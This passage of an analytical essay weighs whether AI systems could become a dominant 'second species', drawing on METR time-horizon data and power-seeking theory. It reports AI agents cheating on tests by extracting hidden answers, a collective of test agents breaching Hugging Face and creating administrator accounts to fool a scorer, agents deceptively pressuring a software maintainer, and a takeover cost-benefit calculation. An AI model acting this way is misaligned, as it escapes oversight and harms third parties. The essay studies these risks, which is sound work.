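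Running many machines at once can also bring control in work where there is little room for greater skill. No taxi driver, human or machine, can be a hundred times better than a good one, but a company could run a million good automated drivers at once and control much of a city's transport.

### Things that thinking can't speed up

Suppose a new kind of power station takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of pouring concrete, testing parts and waiting for permits. Making the thinking a thousand times faster would shorten the project to just over six years, and even infinitely fast thinking would save only another day or two. Grace describes a similar possibility if headroom turns out to be small, in which science has a brief golden age but advances very quickly only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck.

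People are also slow to adopt new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods, the applications built with them, and the adoption of those applications each advance at their own pace. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these stages with language models, AI code editors, and individuals who use those editors to make simple apps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical areas to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators move slowly. High exam scores are therefore a poor predictor of how much AI will change the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained under human control.

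Electricity is a good example of such a delay. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories gained little productivity from electric motors until the 1920s. At first many owners replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair objection, because a software company can give a new model to millions of users overnight, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy and install each motor. Unlike electricity, AI could also help redesign workplaces and fill in permit applications. Some delays would remain, such as the time concrete takes to set.

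Slow adoption also doesn't rule out the gradual scenario, in which people lose influence over decades, though it would give them more time to notice and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to use that time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that resilience, their general approach to adapting to AI, matters for both diffuse risks and catastrophes.

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Mueller (2025) objects more broadly to the assumption that superior calculating ability would give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions. A data centre, for example, needs electricity, cooling water and people to replace broken parts.

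Intelligence alone doesn't bring unlimited power, but no one needs unlimited power to control a great deal. Most presidents couldn't repair a power line, so they rely on people who are paid to do it. An AI system could rely on human workers in the same way as long as it had money or authority, or the workers believed they were working for someone else. This dependence would limit the system only if the workers knew they were serving it and were willing to stop.

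### Ownership and permission

Affordances are what a society allows an actor to do, such as own property, sign contracts, hold office or run machines. They determine how much of its earnings an AI system gets to keep. Grace thinks AI systems would probably not be paid, because they would work without pay, and that their owners would keep the proceeds. A system might then do brilliant work for a decade and end up no richer. It might gain a little influence in other ways, for example by writing advertisements that sold the product and slightly promoted its own aims.

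Distrust would hold AI systems back further. Even if one did a job as well as a person, an employer who couldn't check its values would have reason to prefer the person. Suppose an AI accountant saves a firm $100,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the firm does better without it. If testing or experience showed the true chance to be 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $20,000 and the firm should use it. Distrust therefore protects human control only while AI systems are unreliable or hard to verify.

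Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, and argue that people can limit the power of AI systems even as their capability grows. A bank might let a program recommend loans but require a person to approve them. In his slides, Narayanan expects human work to shift towards specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. Mueller, who works at Georgia Tech, wants rules written for particular sectors. In Malone's summary for the university, doctors would regulate medical AI and lawyers would deal with AI and copyright.

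Kulveit and colleagues explain why such limits could weaken. Employers of human workers must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and follow safety rules, but few equivalent rules apply to AI labour, which makes it cheaper. A firm or country that relaxes its restrictions may gain an advantage over those that keep them. Rules for one sector also don't prevent a company that grew rich in another from lobbying to change them.

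Legal authority can also outlast real control. From the middle of the seventh century, Frankish kings kept their crown while officials called mayors of the palace increasingly ran the government and the army. In 751 one of these mayors, Pepin the Short, deposed the king and took the crown. AI systems that managed a company's money, hiring and contracts might have a similar hold over it, even if humans still legally owned it. The owners could try to take back control, but they might no longer know how to run the company without the AI systems.

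Ownership is therefore a strong limit on a system while people can replace it, but a weaker one once they depend on it. Even a strong limit might mainly benefit the owners. If AI did most of the world's work and a thousand people owned it, humans would still be in charge, but most would have little say.

### People with AI tools

Grace argues that AI agents should be compared with people who have the best AI tools of the day. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with the image generators available by late 2022. If tools keep improving alongside agents, the gap between agents and people with tools might never become overwhelming. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that human power has historically come more from tools than from raw intelligence.

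Grace also gives three reasons why agents might have an advantage. Developers may find it impossible to build an equivalent tool without producing an agent. An agent has access to the final goal at every step, while a tool handles one part of a task without that information. And using an ability in one's own mind is usually quicker than using a tool. For example, being good at mental arithmetic is more useful in a supermarket than having a calculator, which takes time to get out. But using a calculator adds almost no time to arranging a mortgage, which takes weeks. Grace therefore thinks that people with tools might keep up on large, one-off tasks even if agents do better at fast ones, such as responding to a rapidly changing conflict.

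A commenter on her essay replied that if AI is better than a human, two AIs working together will beat a human working with an AI. Chess has moved in that direction. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters could also use computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little in a normal game.

In business and politics, unlike in chess, people don't all agree on what counts as winning, so someone has to decide what a company or a country should aim for. A person may control a task while contributing very little to it, just as a taxi passenger chooses the destination without driving. But the passenger can enforce that choice only if she notices when the car is going somewhere else and can make it stop.

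## Are AI systems becoming more agentic, singly and together?

How easily people can notice and stop an AI system depends partly on how much it can do between checks. If the two-step argument is right about AI, that amount should grow as systems become more intelligent, and the most immediate danger should come from systems that act together. For several years, researchers have measured how long a task a single system can manage. The best evidence about groups comes from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that were each supposed to take a test alone joined in an attack on a company that nobody had asked them to interact with.

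### How METR measures time horizons

A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this nonprofit, which tests AI models, arrives at the figure. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the task and times those who succeed. It then gives a model the same tasks, six times each, and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of the human time, which comes to this:

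P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

- P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.
- β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the job, so an engineer who already knows a company's code might finish a "two-hour" task in much less.

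Time horizons measure a mixture of intelligence and agency. To do well, a model has to understand the problem, but also make a plan, act on a computer and recover from its mistakes. The goal always comes from METR. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, call this "functional" agency, in which a system chooses its own means but not its own ends. A long horizon therefore shows how far a system can get with a goal someone gives it, but not whether it would pursue one that nobody gave it.

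### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | about 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | about 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

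The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

The uncertainty is large and has grown along with the time horizons. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours. For Opus 4.5 the first interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, and for Opus 4.6 from 6 hours to 98. Few of METR's tasks took people that long, so when a model solved nearly all of them, METR had little evidence of where it would start to fail. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

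Cheating also makes a model's horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. The horizon METR calculated depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. Counting them as failures makes the model seem less capable, even though finding an unauthorised way to reach a goal takes agency and can give people more reason to worry.

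Despite these problems, the growth is too large to be measurement error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time at three to four months. In November 2026 METR published results on much longer and more open-ended tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

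### Do horizons rise with general capability?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Its units are arbitrary, so only differences between models matter. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 167.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose 24 points and METR's horizon grew about 61-fold. That is nearly six doublings, or one for about every four points. If that ratio had held, the next 17 points would have meant about four more doublings and a horizon of roughly 64 hours for GPT-6 Astra. This is only an extrapolation, and the technology writer Ramez Naam objects to this kind of reasoning in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work,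 and that the gap is widening.

Intelligence and agency have risen together, as the long-run step predicts. But any two things that improve steadily over three years will appear closely related. The two measures also overlap, since some of the benchmarks in Epoch's index test coding too. To find out whether intelligence raised agency, we need cases where one changed and the other stayed the same.

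### How much comes from training and tools?

In one such case, the model stayed the same and its tools changed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a system has to explore and learn to solve. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with neutral software around it and 99.9% with a specialized version. The model was presumably just as intelligent both times, so much of an apparent gain in ability can come from the surrounding software. Better software might help less with a week of office work than it did with these puzzles.

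METR's tests come closer to the opposite case, because they give most models similar tools. Horizons still grew from minutes to hours, so tools can't explain the whole rise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes it to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use. Reasoning is part of intelligence, but a habit of checking one's work and trying again may come more from training. According to Newsroom America, the recent gains in coding and maths came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching a correct result. A model rewarded for finishing thousands of tasks is likely to become better at solving problems and more inclined to keep going.

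The best explanation is therefore that intelligence made long tasks possible, and developers chose to make models more agentic by training them to finish such tasks and giving them computers. This supports the long-run step in a weaker form than the comparison with other species suggests, because an AI system's agency also depends on its developers. The weaker form may be enough in practice, because developers have strong commercial reasons to keep supplying tools, and the economic and legal limits on AI systems also depend on other people's choices.

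### Where agents still fall short

Someone who relies on a machine usually needs it to work more than half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, gives METR's horizon for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%. Putting those two figures into the formula above makes β about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 about a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, so the last figure is a rough guide at best.

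Unreliability matters most in plans with many steps. If a plan has ten steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole plan works about 11% of the time. But if the system can notice a failure and retry the step once, each step works 96% of the time and the whole plan about 66%. A small improvement in recovering from mistakes can make a long plan much more dangerous, provided that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone.

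Real research is messier than METR's tasks, and OpenAI's own figures show how much harder it is. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the share of research tasks that OpenAI's coding agents completed:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | Latest figure, published November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
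| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had also said in September that people still had to step in on more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but in only 29% of those that involved building environments to train or test models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved. If they handed over harder ones, the figures understate progress.

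Since March, the success rate had doubled on the shorter tasks and grown more than 2.5-fold on the longer ones, which fits both Naam's view and the opposite one. Agents in real work are far behind what a 16-hour horizon suggests, but they are catching up on tasks that take a researcher most of a day. The typical amount of agent work per OpenAI researcher also rose from four hours a day to about 46, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once.

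Agents are weakest at deciding what is worth doing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes agents that worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results. Two case studies can't establish a general rule, but METR found something similar in November when it asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. People also came up with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One OpenAI researcher told the company that he was better than the models at seeing which ideas deserved attention, but he doubted that this would last.

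AI can accelerate research a great deal without this kind of judgment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants rather than leaving them to work alone. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. If the finding is right, more intelligent systems are already speeding up the development of their successors, while people still choose the direction.

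### Many agents or one mind?

Everything so far concerns agents working alone, but the short-run step of the argument is about groups. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the important changes to happen in groups. They reject the familiar picture of a single machine that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organizing minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, as part of a system that they say was more intelligent than he was.

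Evans and colleagues expect AI to follow the same path. An agent with a hard problem can already make copies of itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. They imagine billions of people working with even more agents, and intelligence "growing like a city". They also cite their own research on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose reasoning resembles an argument between several people. Strengthening this conversational pattern made the models more accurate on hard tasks.

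The historical part of this argument fits the evidence on culture and cooperation. The research on reasoning models is weaker support, because the voices inside one model, unlike the members of real groups, don't have separate tasks, budgets or interests to disagree about. The scribe example also makes intelligence hard to tell apart from collective agency. An office that keeps a city fed can clearly get things done, whether or not it makes sense to call it intelligent.

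If Evans and colleagues are right, a large population of moderately capable agents that organized themselves well could be enough for the second species argument to hold, even if no single machine outthought humanity. Miehling and colleagues likewise argue that developers who study models one at a time will underestimate what groups of them can do. Evans and colleagues are still fairly hopeful. They propose institutions in which AI systems with different values check one another, as courts check governments, and they expect people to remain part of them. These checks would work only if the AI systems stayed independent of one another.

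### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI's July 2026 test of how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The report is based on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

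Many of the tasks were impossible by accident. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents, and on 8 July set up an unauthorised message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents gained access to parts of its internal systems and took some private data and code.

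The agents seem to have been trying to pass their test. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. METR used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Apparent motive (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
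| Learning about or reaching the scorer | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't check these classifications in detail, but they match what OpenAI found in its own technical report. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on the check they expected, so they could have got full marks days earlier with an answer they could already produce.

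The attack is a clear example of pursuing an instrumental goal, since access to Hugging Face was of no use to the agents in itself. Many had only a vague idea of how it would help and joined in the hope that one of them would find something useful.

### How well did the agents cooperate?

The agents' cooperation was impressive in some ways. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others passed those assignments on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that started with this coordinator. Agents invented personal mailboxes, rules for reserving shared equipment, and a way to prove who had written a message. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test but might help the rest. METR noticed no agents living off the others' work, a common problem in human groups.

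Agents also built on one another's discoveries, much as people do in cumulative culture. The agent that founded the board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more time left. At least two agents independently invented mailboxes, and others copied the idea. After the period METR studied, another set of agents found the board and adopted the method of signing messages. This happened among copies of just two models, which may have helped. METR suggests the agents understood one another's very terse messages because they had so much in common.

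But the cooperation often broke down. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. They made confident but wrong predictions about when their machines would restart. By 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. METR thinks the group reached some results that no single agent could have, but says some of the coordination may have been more distracting than useful.

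Part of this cooperation came from training. OpenAI trains its models to share work with copies of themselves through an official tool. It believes this habit spread to situations where the tool was missing, and that training sometimes rewarded this behavior. Attempts to get around technical limits also became more common over the course of one of the main model's training runs. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the main model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale. The 95% share doesn't show that the main model was more inclined to attack, since OpenAI may have run more copies of it.

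In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions its customers use could reduce models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. If an independent test confirms this, equally intelligent models can take very different amounts of unauthorised action, depending on the software and instructions developers give them. Many agents in the incident wrote that the attack was outside their task, but METR found that this rarely held them back, although one agent refused to take part.

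### How the incident ended

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents' control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI took longer to work out what had happened. In late June, its staff had noticed agents using a message board and decided they didn't need to stop the test. Agents went on breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. It stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July, it had stopped all use and training of the main model.

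OpenAI calls this the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". It is strong evidence for the short-run step, since agents that were each stuck on a test together broke into a real company without anyone telling them to. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. But the agents never gained lasting control. They depended on computers that OpenAI owned, and most of their activity ended when those runs did. The case also doesn't show that the agents shared goals for long. They shared an obstacle for a few days, because they all had to satisfy the same scorer to pass. Agents with unrelated or conflicting tasks might have cooperated much less.

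The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. This is a problem for the proposal by Evans and colleagues that AI systems should check one another, because an auditor that adopts the point of view of the agent it is auditing is a weak check.

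### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident between 25 and 28 July. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute examined 122 test runs of seven models and found 19 actions that went beyond the test's intended scope, spread across 10 runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and the other two came from a single run of another model.

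Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried persistently, and possibly deceptively, to get a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, caused no real-world harm.

The count shows that unauthorised action is not limited to OpenAI's models or to agents that have found hundreds of others to help them. It doesn't show how often AI systems would behave like this in ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what not to do online. A person in their position would probably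 still have known not to deceive a stranger, but clearer instructions might have prevented some of the 19 actions. The tests also covered only two cybersecurity challenges, so the concentration of actions in Mythos 5 could reflect how that model handled those two problems.

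## Would a more powerful species have reason to harm weaker ones?

Having the power to harm someone is different from having a reason to. A firefighter could break down almost any front door, but does so only when the house is on fire. If AI systems did become more powerful than people, what they did with that power would depend on their goals. Some critics of the second species argument think that AI systems would have no reason to harm anyone.

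### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun doesn't think greater intelligence gives a species reason to harm weaker ones. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in their own ancestors. Intelligence helped primates rise in rank and reproduce, but like horns or claws, it is a means rather than a goal. Natural selection also gave animals an instinct to survive. AI systems never went through natural selection, so engineers can apply the systems' intelligence to whatever goals they choose.

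Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun acknowledge that male elephants fight for dominance and that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, but they suggest that the drive for dominance follows testosterone more closely than intelligence. These exceptions support their case, because nothing suggests that male elephants are more intelligent than females, so something other than intelligence must explain why the males fight more.

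LeCun has repeated the argument many times since. In a post reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he predicted that AI systems would surpass people in every domain but that people would still set the agenda. He said AI would not be designed to compete with humans for resources and compared future systems to a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes him saying AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit". At a conference in India in February 2026, he said that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines would want to dominate only if people built that desire into them. "Of course, we won't do that," he added, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026).

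In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he expects scientists to direct AI systems much as an adviser directs PhD students. Even if the systems are better at research, he says, "we will still be their boss". He notes that PhD students, unlike AI systems, are supposed to become independent in the end.

The comparison with staff is only partly reassuring. Most assistants never overthrow their boss, but they have salaries, reputations and a fear of prison to restrain them. Even so, Pepin the Short deposed the king he served. LeCun's "of course" is also too quick, because developers don't write a model's drives by hand. They train the model and then test it to find out what it does. OpenAI didn't intend to build agents that break into other companies, but its training seems to have encouraged some of the habits behind the Hugging Face attack.

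### Harm without a drive to dominate

LeCun could be right about the drive to dominate and still be wrong about the danger. People who put down ant poison usually do it because they want a clean kitchen and the ants are in the way, not because they feel any urge to rule over ants.

Getting rid of the ants is only an instrumental goal. Some instrumental goals help with almost anything, as money helps both a gambler and a charity. In 2012 Bostrom gave the standard statement of this idea, *instrumental convergence*. Some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is an obvious candidate. A delivery robot can't deliver a parcel after someone scraps it, so it has a reason to avoid being scrapped even if it doesn't fear destruction.

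A more powerful species might also harm weaker ones to get resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, cite an extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine assigned to prove a famous mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet, including the people, into computing equipment. LeCun's point that AI would not be designed to compete with people for resources doesn't rule this out, since a housing estate can displace badgers without being designed to compete with them. Ngo distinguishes power that an agent seeks as a means from power it seeks for its own sake, and LeCun's argument deals only with the second.

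The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a small, real example of harm done in pursuit of another goal, since they seem to have been trying only to pass their test.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues tried to replace such examples with mathematics. They model the world as a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

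Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good, or go through a door and settle permanently in room A or room B. The three outcomes carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms has it in the other four. An agent that cares about the long run should therefore go through the door in twice as many cases as it should switch itself off. With 99 rooms behind the door, the ratio would be 99 to 1. The door is more often the better choice only because it leads to more of the possible outcomes.

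Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more the agent cares about distant rewards.
- V*(s, γ) is the total reward that the best policy would collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less.
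- R(s) is the reward in the current state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it.
- The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3. If it can choose the best of nine states, its power is 0.9, and with 99 states it is 0.99. Under these assumptions, more options always increase an agent's power, but the first few add far more than the rest.

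The main results generalize the example of the door. If the options in one place include a copy of the options in another, the first place gives at least as much power for "most" reward functions. Under some further conditions, going there is also at least as likely to be the best move. "Most" here means that at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards favour the place with more options as favour the other. Many models treat shutdown as a state with no way out, so in them the optimal policy for most reward functions avoids it.

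Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies tend to take resources from people when the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. They made no claim about when such behaviour might become plausible. The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally, which no trained system does. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes the theory more realistic by extending it to learned policies. But developers reward a model for being helpful rather than picking rewards by shuffling them, and most shuffles of that reward would produce something nobody would train on purpose.

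### Thorstad and Gallow's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims about AI systems:

1. Power would help them with many different goals.
2. They will pursue power.
3. They will pursue so much power that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom's statement covers the first two, but an argument for existential catastrophe needs the third. The philosopher Thorstad uses himself as an example. He wants money because it would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with several values might likewise want more power but refuse to do anything terrible to get it.

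Whether it would refuse depends on the values it ends up with, and Thorstad doubts they will be bad enough. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals without threatening anyone. He also thinks language models understand morality too well to make the crude mistakes in many thought experiments. In one of Russell's, a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

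The Hugging Face incident a month later is a good reason not to rely on answers like that. A model can recognize that an action is wrong and still take it, as many of those agents did and as people can.

Thorstad's objections to the theorems themselves are more convincing. One is that a tendency to resist shutdown doesn't explain why an AI system would try to disempower people. That tendency matters mainly if the system is already doing something that makes people want to stop it.

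Another objection uses an imaginary place that Thorstad calls Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the off switch with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the agent's world, so the reasoning behind the theorems implies that most agents should choose to go there. If that is right, the danger is easy to fix. But a clever agent might notice that all the sheep-counting states are about equally pointless. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, including whether it will avoid being switched off.

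Finally, an agent acts on the rewards it actually has. An agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down, no matter how many rearrangements of its rewards would have led it to do something else. The rearrangements matter only if its developers could easily have given it one of them by mistake.

These objections weaken the theorems as predictions about real AI systems. They weaken the simpler point about the delivery robot less, because that point didn't depend on counting anything. The robot can't deliver parcels from Dreamland or from a scrapyard.

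The philosopher Dmitri Gallow used a different method, applying decision theory to agents with random desires. He found that they would tend to keep their options open and preserve their desires, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic. It defends "an important kernel of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but not the whole argument that this makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous.

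### When is taking over a good plan?

Even an agent with no scruples has to consider whether seizing control is worth the effort. Grace says she would like some good romance, and control of the universe would probably help if she could have it without any effort. But she thinks trying to take over the universe would be a ridiculous way to find romance, and that the same is true of almost every human goal. An AI system trying to increase Amazon's market share might get people to buy far too many things without murder ever seeming like its best strategy.

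Whether it makes sense for an AI system to try to take full control depends on what it would give up by trying and on its chance of success. Suppose it can get 90% of what it wants by lawful means, full control would get it 100%, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. Trying makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90%. If lawful means would get it only 20%, any chance above 20% is enough.

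Grace's reassurance therefore depends partly on takeover staying difficult. As AI systems become more powerful, a takeover becomes more likely to succeed, so an attempt that was once absurd may become sensible. The reassurance also depends on the system's goal. A system that wants one tidy house can get nearly everything it wants without conflict, but one that wants as many tidy houses as possible will always be short of land. Restrictions on AI systems make a takeover harder, but they may also give a system more reason to attempt one by reducing what it can get otherwise.

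### Bees, wolves and jellyfish

Unequal species can live together without conflict. Some help each other, some avoid each other and many ignore each other. Optimists can argue that these relationships are far more common than extermination, and that AI systems would probably settle into one of them with humans, even if their goals differed from ours.

Humans and honeybees benefit each other. People could wipe out honeybees, but instead they breed them, house them and treat their diseases, because bees pollinate crops and make honey. Gut bacteria also benefit from living with people, getting a warm place to live while helping with digestion. AI systems might similarly keep people for something humans do well, such as noticing how food tastes or finding a rare orchid.

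But usefulness protects only species that are useful, and only while they remain so. In 2015 David Kleijn and colleagues reported that just 2% of wild bee species do almost 80% of the crop pollination that wild bees provide, so a farmer who cared only about crops could ignore most of the others. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries did their work more cheaply, not because people had turned against horses. Similarly, a system that can build a robot to hunt for orchids may no longer need people to do it.

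Geladas, grass-eating monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, let Ethiopian wolves walk among them even though a wolf could easily catch a young gelada. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that wolves caught rodents in 67% of their attempts among the monkeys, compared with 25% elsewhere. This gives the wolves a reason not to attack young geladas. The benefit to the monkeys is less clear, though the wolves may keep other predators away.

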